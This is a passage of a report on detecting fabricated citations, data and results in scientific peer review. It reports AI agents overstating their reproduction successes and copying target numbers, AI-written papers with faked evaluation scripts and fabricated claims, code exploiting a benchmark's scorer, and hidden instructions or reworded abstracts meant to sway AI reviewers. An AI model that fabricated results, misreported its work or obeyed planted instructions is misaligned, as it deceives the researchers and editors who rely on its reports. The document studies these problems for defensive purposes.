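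It worked much better to have the lookup program check every reference first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate only those the program could not decide. Together they caught 99.0% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they regard these results as an upper bound on how well such a system would do elsewhere. If 2% of references were faulty, the rate they use for a realistic venue, about one in three of the combined system's flags would be correct, compared with about one in ten for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without lookups.

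A model may also fail to search when told to. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *CiteAudit* that commercial chatbots did not reliably carry out a verifiable search when asked to.

Both studies scored verdicts on references, not reviews. No known study has measured how many invented citations an AI reviewer catches while reviewing a whole manuscript. The results could be quite different, since o3's performance in *BadScientist* changed greatly when it looked for fabricated research as part of a full review.

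### How a citation checker works

A dedicated checker looks up every reference and applies a fixed rule to the result. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes one that runs offline on an ordinary laptop, so an editor doesn't have to upload a confidential manuscript. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a web tool on AtomGPT.org.

Suppose a paper contains this invented reference:

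> A. Moreau and T. Lindqvist. 2024. Detecting sarcasm in short reviews of hotels. Workshop on Online Opinion, pages 12–20.

Suppose also that the closest real paper is "Detecting sarcasm in short reviews of books", by other authors at another workshop. (This paper is invented for the example too.)

The first step is to extract the reference list from the PDF and split it into entries. This can be difficult because a list may run across columns and pages. When Sakai and colleagues tried the widely used program GROBID on conference papers, it sometimes extracted only about 10 of 50 references. HalluCiteChecker therefore rejoins entries that a line or page break has split.

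The checker then parses each entry into fields. HalluCiteChecker uses a small model to label each word as part of the title, authors, date or another field, and keeps the title for matching. The AtomGPT checker uses a language model for this step, so it may parse the same reference differently on another run.

By default, HalluCiteChecker searches local copies of the ACL Anthology, arXiv and the computer science bibliography DBLP. The AtomGPT checker searches only Semantic Scholar, a much larger index that covers many fields. A checker that searches several databases needs a rule for combining the results. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if all of the databases lack it, and sending it to a person if only one lacks it.

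The fourth step is to score the match. HalluCiteChecker counts the single-character edits, $d$, needed to turn one title into the other, and divides by the length of the longer title:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}.$$

Changing "hotels" to "books" takes four edits, and the longer title has 44 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 4/44, or 0.91. The program accepts scores of 0.9 or higher, so it would treat the invented reference as real. A stricter threshold would reject it but also reject more genuine titles that contain a typing or extraction error.

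The AtomGPT checker also compares authors and venues. It scores each field from 0 to 100 and combines the scores for title ($s_t$), authors ($s_a$) and venue ($s_j$):

$$S = 0.60\,s_t + 0.25\,s_a + 0.15\,s_j.$$

With a title score of 91, an author score of 0 and a venue score of 40, the reference would get a total of about 61. The tool would label it "partial", the label for totals from 60 to 79. References scoring 80 or more are labelled "verified", and those below 60 "likely hallucinated". But if the parser had failed to read the authors, the tool would have used the title score in place of the author score, raising the total to about 83, and would have labelled the reference "verified".

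The last step is to report the results. HalluCiteChecker can highlight unmatched references in the PDF. The AtomGPT checker shows the closest real paper beside the score for each field, so an editor would see at once that the authors are different.

### Tests of the two checkers

Sakai and colleagues mainly measured speed. On the first 100 long papers from ACL 2025, HalluCiteChecker took an average of 7.2 seconds per paper on a recent MacBook Pro and about 35 seconds on the slowest of three computers. At the faster speed, one laptop could check 20,000 submissions in about 40 hours.

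They give no catch rate or false-alarm rate. They report only that the program found the invented citations they had already identified in papers from EMNLP 2025, a computational linguistics conference. This is weak evidence because their earlier search used the same title threshold and most of the same databases, so citations that this method tends to miss would not have been included in the test.

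Neralla and colleagues tested the AtomGPT checker on 100 invented citations that the company GPTZero had found in accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers. The checker labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". It therefore caught 94% of them if "partial" counts as a flag, and 66% if only "likely hallucinated" does.

Author names were a better sign of an invented citation than titles were. The average author score was 8 among the 78 citations whose authors the tool could read, while the average title score was 62. The tool missed six citations, all with titles almost identical to those of real papers. In two of them, most or all of the authors matched as well. The other four passed because the formula gives the title so much weight. If the title matches perfectly and the tool can't read the venue, an author score of 20, or one correct surname in five, is enough for a "verified"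 label. Neralla and colleagues suggest giving the authors more weight or withholding the label when they don't match.

The test contained no genuine references, so a tool that flagged everything would have scored 100%. It also included only citations that GPTZero's own checker had found.

### False alarms on real reference lists

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compared five free tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including works they could not verify, wrong identifiers and mismatched authors. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

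| Tool | Faulty references caught | Sound references flagged | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 36 of 71 | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 | 34 of 71 | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 | 28 of 71 | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 | 53 of 71 | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 | 20 of 71 | 55% | 28% |

Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to several causes. The tools misread references in PDFs, were sensitive to the formatting of BibTeX files (structured reference lists), searched incomplete databases and hit limits on how often they could query them. Some also depended on extra components that users had to set up correctly.

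The design of individual tools probably explains some of the results. HalluCiteChecker matches only titles, so it can't detect when a real title is listed with the wrong authors, and its default databases omit most work outside computer science. HalRef is designed for papers in the format of the ACL conferences. It flagged correct references about as often as faulty ones, so its flags didn't help identify the faulty ones in this test. The test used only three documents, one of which contained 26 of the 33 faulty references, so the exact rates could easily differ on other documents.

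Shi and colleagues ran a larger test, using 467 faulty and 2,889 sound references from real papers, plus an artificial set of 2,500 references with deliberate errors and 3,586 sound ones. Their own system searches the web for each reference, then checks scholarly databases if the result is unclear. Each cell below gives the catch rate, then the false-alarm rate.

| System | References from real papers | Artificial set |
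|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 95.1% / 5.2% | 97.1% / 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% / 14.3% | 75.2% / 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.7% / 26.2% | 99.0% / 93.8% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% / 47.0% | 72.4% / 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.4% / 47.7% | 91.4% / 0.0% |

CiteAudit did best, but its own developers built the benchmark. Shi and colleagues argue that the artificial set is realistic because GPTZero had the same catch rate on it as on real papers. That comparison omits sound references, which GPTZero wrongly flagged nearly three times as often in real papers as in the artificial set. GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms on the artificial set but flagged almost half of the sound references from real papers. A venue should therefore measure false alarms on reference lists from its own field before relying on a checker.

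Test results differ partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a fault. Shi and colleagues count a reference to a real work as fake if a main detail is wrong. When Kim and colleagues stopped counting such references as invented, their lookup program ranked ahead of the combined system that had beaten it.

### How common invented citations are

Sakai and colleagues searched all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main computational linguistics conferences. They confirmed at least one invented citation in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. EMNLP 2025 had 154 of them, or 3.7% of its papers. The true number is probably higher, because they examined only references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL venue.

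The best-known count of invented citations comes from GPTZero, which sells a citation checker and so has an interest in finding them. It scanned the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and reported 100 invented citations in 53 of them (1.1%). Its staff checked each citation by hand, and the list is public. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) says that three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. Neralla and colleagues report that it classified 66 of the 100 citations as wholly invented and 27 as real references with some false details.

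Reviewers may not have checked the references. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% of reviewers said they did not thoroughly inspect references, and 41.5% of authors admitted to copying BibTeX entries without checking them.

Counts from 2026 suggest the problem has persisted. The organisers of ACL 2026 found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 papers they had already accepted. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 invented citations in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. Most came from the SIGCSE TS 2026 conference, where they affected 2.3% of papers. Most of the suspicious references in the study were ordinary mistakes or valid variants.

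The share is lower in biomedicine but has risen quickly. Badalova and Mayr summarise an audit, published in *The Lancet*, of about 2.5 million papers. It found an invented citation in one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. They also describe a study that estimated about 147,000 invented citations in 2025 across arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. The estimates ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint server used mainly in the social sciences.

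These two studies report very different rates of invented citations in PubMed Central. The *Lancet* audit confirmed 4,046 among some 97 million references, or about 0.004%, while the other study estimated 0.27% for 2025. The dates explain some of the difference, but the methods probably matter more. The audit covered only references with an identifier such as a DOI, and it confirmed cases individually. The other study counted titles that it could not match, and attributed any increase over the pre-LLM rate to invention. Neither study shows that a language model produced any particular citation.

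### The work of checking flags

Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work, because each paper has many references. Suppose a conference receives 20,000 submissions with 40 references each, and nearly all of those 800,000 references are sound. If a checker wrongly flags 0.5% of the sound ones, people have to check about 4,000 false flags, which would take about 200 hours at three minutes each.

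The flags would affect many honest authors. If errors were independent, a paper with 40 sound references would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag, so about 3,600 papers would need a closer look. CiteAudit's false-alarm rate of 5.2% would produce about 41,000 false flags, and nearly nine in ten papers would have at least one.

The assumed rate of 0.5% is low compared with the tests above, but Sakai and colleagues came close to it, flagging 4,104 of 741,656 references (0.55%) in 2,950 papers. Their rate was low partly because they checked only references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL venue. Only one in ten of the flagged papers contained an invented citation.

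A paper with several flagged references is much more likely to contain an invented citation than a paper with one. Sakai and colleagues confirmed an invented citation in 5% of papers with one flagged reference, 41% of those with three and all ten of those with nine or more. An organiser short of time could start with the papers that have the most flags. Checking only papers with four or more flags would have reduced the number to examine from 2,950 to 77, but it would have found only 59 of the 295 papers with invented citations.

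### What an invented citation proves about a paper

An invented citation proves that nobody consulted the cited source, because it doesn't exist, but the experiments may still be real. None of the counts above measured whether invented citations and invented experiments tend to occur together. An author may have done the research properly and then had a chatbot fill out the related-work section. Or the author may have copied the citation without using a chatbot, because false entries also appear in Google Scholar and in other papers' reference lists.

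Some researchers consider invented references a minor fault. *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* quotes a colleague of its author who considers them "very much typos" that leave a paper's conclusions unchanged. This is reasonable when the invented work is one of five cited in passing for a familiar point, but much less so when it is the only support for a claim or the source of a number used in the analysis. An editor could therefore ask how much of the argument would remain without the citation.

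There is weak evidence that papers with suspicious citations are worse on average. In the review round that fed ACL 2025, Sakai and colleagues could not match at least one reference in 30.3% of the submissions that had been made public, compared with 17.7% of the papers accepted at the conference. Reviewers may have rejected more of these papers for other weaknesses. But the figures include many papers flagged by mistake, and the public submissions may not be typical.

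A reference list that passes these checks is weak evidence that the research is genuine. Someone who invents an experiment can cite real papers throughout. They can also run a free checker before submission and replace whatever it flags with real papers, which may not support the claims. Citation checks are therefore better at catching careless authors than at catching people who deliberately fabricate research.

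### What venues do about invented citations

ICLR 2026 treated invented citations as a violation of its code of ethics and rejected the papers without completing their review. Its checker searched several databases and the web. Because the checker raised false alarms, an area chair first examined the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked all of them again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper, and authors could appeal.

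ACL 2026's programme chairs used an automated system to check the final versions of accepted papers for fabricated citations. After human experts confirmed the flags, the chairs rejected more than 100 papers, whose authors had to resubmit through the normal process. Some had already planned their travel. The chairs called fabricating a citation "a serious breach of ethics" and rejected the use of a language model as an excuse.

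EMNLP 2026 may go further. According to GPTZero, which supplies the checker, the conference checks every reference in every submission, and senior committee members verify the flags. A paper with any unverifiable reference may be rejected, and all its authors may be barred from EMNLP 2026 and 2027. "Unverifiable" is broader than "non-existent", so if the committee applied it literally, it could penalise an author for citing a real but obscure report.

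NeurIPS was less decisive about the papers it had already accepted. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post critical of the conference, quotes the NeurIPS board's statement that it is "actively monitoring developments". Badalova and Mayr cite a *Nature* report that arXiv will ban researchers who use invented references.

Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties, especially for papers that a conference has already accepted. They point out that authors can copy false entries from databases in good faith, and that reviewers accepted these papers for their contributions. They would give authors a checker to use before submission and ask them to correct any faulty references. A correction is enough unless a claim depended on the missing source, in which case the author also has to find other support for it or withdraw it.

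## Checking where data, results and code came from

A fabricated paper can pass file inspection and citation checks, so a venue usually needs evidence from outside the manuscript to show that the results are invented. A provenance check uses such evidence to establish where data, results, code or a file came from and whether anyone altered them. Jiang and colleagues recommend these checks after their *BadScientist* experiment. In tests, comparing papers with their code revealed many results that the code did not support. But results in honest papers often fail to reproduce, and an author who controls all the records can forge them too.

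### What a results table can't show

Suppose a paper tests whether a plant extract helps seeds to germinate, and reports these results:

| Treatment | Seeds sown | Germinated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 120 | 78 | 65.0% |
| Extract | 120 | 96 | 80.0% |

The percentages match the counts, and a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.009. The table is invented for this example, but a real greenhouse experiment could have produced the same numbers, so a reviewer can't tell from the table whether the experiment took place.

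Checking whether the reported numbers follow from the data is separate from checking where the data came from. A reviewer needs the underlying records, with one row per seed, to recount the results. The recount could reveal that an honest author sowed the seeds and miscounted, but it would not expose 240 invented rows that add up perfectly.

A venue may also need to know whether a file has been altered since the author made it. This matters most when a PDF contains hidden text, because organisers sometimes add it themselves. Even if the file is unaltered, the experiment it describes may be invented.

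People are not much better than chance at recognising invented tables. Huang and colleagues showed three doctoral students in computer science 50 tables, half of them fabricated. The area under the curve was 0.66, so the students would rate a random fabricated table as more suspicious than a random real one about 66% of the time. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) ask readers to pick which of two tables is real, then reveal that both are fake.

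### Raw data and statistical tests

A reviewer can recompute the results from deposited data and check whether they match the reported numbers. A match doesn't prove that anyone collected the data, because a short script can generate 240 rows with exactly 78 and 96 germinations. Requiring daily counts, tray numbers and photographs as well makes fabrication harder, because all the records have to agree.

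Some statistical tests need only the manuscript. The free program statcheck recalculates p-values in psychology papers from the statistics printed beside them. If a paper reports *t*(28) = 2.20, *p* = .004, the correct p-value is about .036, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. Another test, GRIM, checks whether a reported average is possible. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so an average of 3.47 can't be right.

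A failed test shows that the paper contains an error, which could be just a typing mistake. The germination table would pass, as would any paper whose author invented the raw data and then analysed them with ordinary software. No known study has measured how many papers fabricated by language models either test catches.

Huang and colleagues tested their detector on deliberately fabricated papers. One of its signals is whether neighbouring values in a table are linked by arithmetic, as when one column gives the gain over another. Such links are more common in real tables. However, as described earlier, the detector missed most papers written by a newer model.

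### Images

Image forensics looks for regions copied within a picture or from another paper, and for patches whose noise or compression differs from their surroundings. A match is strong evidence that two pictures have the same source, but the author may have uploaded the wrong file by mistake. A picture generated from scratch has no original to match. A genuine photograph with a false caption would also pass.

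Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gosselin that found AI detectors were poor at classifying western blots, the images of protein bands common in biology papers. A journal can ask for the original instrument file, which usually contains more detail than the published figure, but an author can edit or fabricate that file too.

### Rerunning the code

Many computer science conferences offer artifact evaluation, in which volunteers check that a paper's code is documented and runs. Papers that pass receive a badge. Keita and Homan note that the process is optional and usually takes place after acceptance. The basic badges show that the code can produce results, but they don't show that it produced the numbers in the paper.

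Often there is no working code to check. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences. In that study, 40% of papers included code or other materials and 44% of those ran successfully, so about 18% of all the papers had working code. Introducing evaluation committees made no statistically significant difference.

AI agents could take over some of this work. In *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 60 sets of materials from software engineering papers. When they replaced the official badge policy with explicit criteria, the agents' exact agreement with human decisions rose by between 10.55 and 28.34 percentage points.

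In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder task of reproducing one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. They fixed in advance how close an agent had to get to the published number. Four agents each tried every paper, using whatever its authors had released. A separate model graded the logs and outputs without relying on the agent's own report.

| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
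|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

An attempt cost $12.21 on average, mostly for computing time. Because most attempts failed, each confirmed reproduction cost $66. The agents' own reports were unreliable. They claimed 128 reproductions, but the grader confirmed 73. One agent claimed fewer successes than it had. In nine runs, the agent copied a number from the authors' files instead of producing it.

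Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so stronger agents might do better. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 93.4% of tasks and 78.0% of papers in a set of 54. Social-science analyses usually need far less computing than training a model, which may explain part of the difference. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents worked without the authors' code, and just over 40% of the coefficients and standard errors that the strongest agents produced exactly matched the originals.

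Judging whether a paper is reproducible seems harder than rerunning it. In *REPRO-Bench* (2025), agents had to grade social-science papers from 1 (irreproducible) to 4 (fully reproducible). The best agent gave the right grade 21.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It cost only about $2 per paper, according to *PaperRepro* (2026), but a venue could not have relied on its grades.

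A successful rerun is good evidence that the code produces the reported number, but a failed one is very weak evidence of fabrication. In 76 of the 400 *RECLAIM* runs, the agent followed the method faithfully and still missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions for comparison, so they can't tell whether the agent, random variation or the paper caused these misses. Some failures have nothing to do with the research. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), an agent got stuck because it could not operate an interactive text editor.

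Suppose a conference received 10,000 submissions, 200 of them fabricated, and flagged every paper that the best *RECLAIM* agent failed to reproduce. Even if every submission came with code, data and trained models, the agent would fail on about 59% of the sound ones. If it also failed on all the fabricated ones, about 3% of the flags would be correct, which is no better than o3's fabrication check in *BadScientist*.

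Independent teams also disagree with one another. In a 19-day challenge run by Hugging Face in 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 papers accepted at ICML. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, an automated judge counted 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced, and 23% had at least one claim that a team contradicted or contested. For 242 papers, different teams got conflicting results. A venue that relied on a single attempt could therefore accuse an author whose results a second team would have reproduced.

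### Comparing the code with the paper

A rerun can also succeed when the experiment is fake, because a program can print the desired result. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, describes an AI-written conference submission that reported a success rate of 85.5%. Its evaluation script added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. Rerunning the script would roughly reproduce the reported number, but anyone who read the code would see that it measured nothing.

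In their system, a coding agent lists every numerical result and figure in a paper, compares each with the code and stored logs, and runs the code when reading it is not enough. They applied it to 144 AI-generated papers with code. The agent verified 50.0% of the 6,978 claims, labelled 21.2% as fabricated and could not settle the other 28.8%. "Fabricated" here means that the paper didn't match its data, code or results, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

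Human experts checked Claude Code's flags on 30 of the papers and confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%. Chen and colleagues did not measure what share of the fabricated claims it caught, but results from OpenAI's Codex suggest that the share was much lower. Codex raised 337 flags on the same 30 papers, and the experts confirmed 270. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, Claude Code found at most 53% of the fabricated claims.

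These checks found problems that AI reviewers mostly missed. Chen and colleagues detected 1,027 fabricated claims in 38 papers from Agents4Science, a conference for papers with AI as the main author, and compared them with the conference's AI reviews. The reviews had raised concerns about 13.8% of the claims, usually because the paper contradicted itself.

Human reviewers can do the same comparison if they have the records. *FARS* (2026) describes an audit in which reviewers checked each claim in an automated research system's papers against the code, logs and raw outputs. Of 282 reviews, 21 (7.4%) mentioned fabricated experimental results.

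None of this shows how well such checks would catch a careful fraudster. Most of the mismatches were shortcuts by AI systems that did little to hide them. A false reported number, for example, usually contradicted a log stored with the paper's code. A fraudster could delete that log, alter it to match or release no code. Chen and colleagues also did not test human-written papers, so the system's false-alarm rate on ordinary submissions is unknown.

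Checking a paper's score and checking its method can lead to different conclusions. *ScientistOne* (2026) audited 75 AI-written papers and found one false score when the submitted code crashed on a rerun. Another paper's code earned a valid score of 0.697 by exploiting a gap in the benchmark's scoring program. The audit also found a paper whose code contained none of the main components described in the text.

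### Logs and signed records

Most machine-learning software can log each experiment's settings, dates and intermediate results. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) propose in *Position* that authors submit these logs with the paper. At a later stage, authors would also submit the model's outputs and the program that turned them into scores. Five experienced reviewers checked two such programs. The shorter one took about 5 minutes and the longer one 45 minutes to an hour.

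This check would catch copying errors and numbers that no run produced. Hicsonmez and colleagues admit that an author could forge the output files, but argue that forging them would be more explicit and harder to excuse.

Software can search the logs for reported numbers, but a simple search accepts far too many claims. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested such a search on papers by AI research agents. In the final test, it accepted 87% of the claims that had the wrong source or none, presumably because large output files contain so many numbers that most values turn up somewhere. When a stricter version certified a claim, it was right 95% of the time, but it certified only 34% of the claims that had a genuine source.

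Authors can also edit ordinary logs. Keita and Homan therefore want an independent service to sign a record of each run. In their system, K-Veritas, the author adds a short prefix to the usual command. An observer program then records the code, the printed output and the computer's activity every second. It reduces the record to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the record does. The service signs the hash with a key that the author never has, and anyone can check the signature.

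If $R$ is the true record and $R^*$ is a different one that an author submits with the signature $\sigma^*$, then

$$P(\text{Verify}(R^*, \sigma^*) = 1 \text{ and } R^* \neq R) \le \varepsilon_{\text{sig}} + \varepsilon_{\text{hash}}.$$

The terms on the right are the chances of forging a signature and of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero, so an author can't change 91.8% to 94.7% after the run without detection.

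But $R$ records whatever program the author ran, so even a script that only printed "94.7%" would get a valid signature. The activity record might expose the script if the paper claimed days of training, but an author could run a long, pointless computation or tamper with the operating system. Keita and Homan acknowledge both attacks. K-Veritas also counts failed and discarded runs, which makes it harder to report only the best one, but it can't count runs that the author made without it. The argument for the system so far rests on this analysis of attacks, not on a measured catch rate.

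Version-control software keeps a dated record of changes to files, but authors can set those dates on their own computers. A timestamp from an outside server proves that a file existed by a certain time, not that its contents are true. Some cameras and editing programs digitally sign a picture and its later edits, which helps show whether it is the original file, but someone could still photograph a staged scene.

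The venue can store a hash of the manuscript PDF when the author uploads it. If a reviewer later finds a hidden instruction, the organisers can check whether the reviewer's copy matches the upload.

### Why detecting AI-written text is not enough

A detector of AI-written text estimates whether a language model wrote the prose, which is weak evidence of whether an experiment took place. Many honest authors use language models for editing, and a fabricator can write by hand or rewrite a model's draft.

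Chen and colleagues' results show that detecting AI-written text is different from detecting fabrication. The 144 papers in their study included 30 from FARS, which writes papers without human involvement. A perfect detector of AI-written text would have flagged all 30, but the coding agent verified 97.9% of the claims in them and found a fabricated claim in only three of the papers.

Such a detector would do no better at an ordinary conference. Suppose that 28% of 9,800 sound submissions contained AI-edited text, in line with the *Nature* survey cited earlier, and that language models had written all 200 fabricated ones. A perfect detector of AI text would flag 2,944 papers, of which about 7% would be fabricated. It would also miss any fabricated paper written by a person. Jiang and colleagues therefore did not intend their fabrication check to flag AI-assisted writing.

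### Cost, privacy and anonymity

The main objection to provenance checks is the work involved. One automated attempt on each of the 22,977 papers that AAAI reviewed would cost about $281,000, at $12.21 per attempt, and people would still have to interpret the failures. A venue could limit the checks to papers near acceptance. For 3,000 such papers, automated attempts would cost about $37,000, and Hicsonmez and colleagues' score check would take reviewers between 250 and 3,000 hours in total.

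Checking a random sample takes even less work but serves mainly as a deterrent. If a conference checked 500 of 10,000 submissions, it would examine about 10 of 200 fabricated ones. The other 190 would go unchecked unless the risk of a check had discouraged their authors from submitting. Checking papers near acceptance makes more sense if the aim is to keep fabricated results out of the published record.

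Some authors can't share their data because the data come from patients or belong to a company. Hicsonmez and colleagues would let these authors explain why they can't share, and let reviewers give the results less weight. K-Veritas avoids part of the problem by never reading the dataset, but then nobody can check whether the data are real. Hicsonmez and colleagues also consider a secure server that would run private code and report the results, but think it too expensive and complicated for the near future. For clinical work, a journal could ask the hospital that holds the records to rerun the analysis.

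Many conferences use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names, and code or logs can reveal who wrote a paper. Authors can put the material in an anonymous repository or online notebook. Hicsonmez and colleagues advise against data that require a licence agreement, since signing one could identify the reviewer. Deleting a username from a signed record invalidates the signature, so the author would have to remove names before the run, or the venue could have someone outside the review check the record.

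Code checks also can't cover every paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues found public code for 40% to 50% of papers at major machine-learning and computer-vision conferences, depending on the venue, and the share fell in 2025. Salunkhe and colleagues found a higher share for NeurIPS 2025, about 77%, perhaps because they also searched the supplementary files.

Outside computing, a study may have no code worth checking. For the germination experiment, an editor could ask for dated photographs, the notebook with the daily counts and the receipt for the seeds, and could also call the greenhouse. An author could forge any of these records, but would have to make them all consistent.

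## What human reviewers and editors add

Almost every check described so far ends with a person, who may look up a flagged reference, read the code or phone the greenhouse. A reviewer who judges the paper before seeing any AI output can catch what the model missed, and one who checks a flag can clear an honest author. Someone who only approves an AI verdict adds the least, because they are likely to repeat its errors. An independent review is a separate safeguard only if a person does it, and at ICML 2026 more than a fifth of the surveyed reviewers who had to work without LLMs admitted using one.

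### Reviewing, checking and approving

An independent human reviewer is valuable mainly because people and models make different mistakes. In a hypothetical example, an AI reviewer misses 40% of fabricated papers, a human misses 50%, and the venue investigates if either raises a concern. If their errors are independent, only 20% of fabricated papers get past both. But if the human sees the AI verdict first and adopts it for 80% of papers, the pair misses 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%, only slightly better than the 40% the AI misses alone.

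An independent reviewer isn't necessarily good at finding faults. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted. Human reviewers also passed the NeurIPS 2025 papers with invented citations. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* partly blames the growth of NeurIPS, whose submissions more than doubled between 2020 and 2025. The organisers had to recruit ever more reviewers, and expertise and thoroughness suffered. A person and a model may also believe the same invented table, so their errors probably overlap more than in the example.

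A person who checks a flag answers a narrower question, such as whether a cited paper exists, and can often settle it. They see only flagged papers, so they can remove false alarms but can't find anything the automated check missed.

A person asked to approve a verdict has already seen it, and disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells area chairs who want to overrule unanimous reviewers to write a justification as thorough as a full review. This rule is sensible when the reviewers are independent people, but if models wrote the reviews, it would make accepting their verdict easier than overruling it.

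### How far AI reviews sway people

*What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) describes earlier research in which users relied too heavily on AI suggestions or rejected accurate ones. Both patterns appear in peer review.

Some evidence suggests that AI reviews shift decisions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* summarises an analysis which found that at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. Papers that received an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers that didn't. Among borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points. The AI-assisted reviews were slightly more lenient, so they may have raised acceptance just by raising the average score, without area chairs giving them extra weight. Matching papers after the fact also can't remove every difference between them.

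Area chairs write meta-reviews, which combine the reviewers' reports into a recommendation. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences. They found that meta-reviews with signs of LLM use were more likely to recommend acceptance than other meta-reviews of papers with the same reviewer scores. This could mean that some chairs approve a model's conclusion, but chairs who use LLMs may be more lenient anyway.

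Other results suggest that chairs discount AI reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares human and AI scores for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one review of each kind. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were closer, at 80% and 75%. The chairs may have given the AI reviews less weight, or the human reviewers may have noticed the same things as the chairs.

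Experiments give clearer evidence of causation. Kim and colleagues describe a randomised study at ICLR 2025 in which 27% of reviewers who received automated feedback on their reviews revised them. At AAAI, few survey respondents said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

Kim and colleagues ran a larger trial at ICML 2026. Among the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either LLM policy, they moved a random tenth to the policy that banned LLMs. ICML accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the rest. The team also randomly assigned reviewers who were willing to work under either policy to one of the two. On 940 papers with reviews under both policies, the average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% interval of about ±0.07.

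This is reassuring about limited assistance, but the permissive policy did not let reviewers ask a model for a verdict. The policies also changed reviewers' behaviour less than their wording suggests. Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, classed 48% of the sampled reviews from the randomised no-LLM group as human-written, compared with 35% from the permissive group. If the policy changed how reviewers worked on only that 13% of reviews, an average difference of 0.07 could mean an effect of about half a point on each of them. If reviewers' own reports of LLM use are more accurate, the policy changed far more reviews, and the effect on each would be at most about a tenth of a point.

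The trial did not include deliberately manipulated papers either. Li and colleagues warn that rewording an abstract could inflate AI reviews and move editors from rejection towards acceptance, but a trial of ordinary submissions can't show how often editors would resist. The case against relying on human approval therefore rests more on calculations about shared errors than on measurements of how often editors defer to AI reviews.

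### When the human reviewer uses a model

After the ICML 2026 review process, Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers anonymously, excluding those the conference had caught. Of the 732 who said they had worked under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using an LLM. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of respondents admitted at least one forbidden use, such as having a model identify strengths and weaknesses (14.8%) or draft an outline or part of the review (16.2%). Many blamed their workload or said the boundary was unclear. One admitted that a model may have influenced their final judgement.

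ICML's main-track papers received nearly four reviews each on average. If 22.5% is the typical rate of model use and reviewers choose independently, about 64% of papers with four reviews under the ban had at least one reviewer who used a model. Much of that use was probably polishing, which need not involve uploading the paper. But a reviewer who uploads the PDF for a summary exposes the model to any hidden instruction. The reviewer may then rely on a distorted summary when writing the review in their own words, so four human reviews may provide fewer than four safeguards.

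Of 160 area chairs in the survey, 75 had also used an LLM, and ICML had given them no specific guidance about it. Among the 72 who described their use, 45.8% used a model to combine the reviewers' views and 8.3% used one to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. If a reviewer and the chair both use the same model, a mistake by the model could affect the decision without anyone having checked it.

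Most reviewers who used LLMs (83.7%) said they had read and verified the output very or extremely carefully. This is weak evidence that they did, because people tend to overrate their own care. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers' confidence did not correlate with the quality of their reviews.

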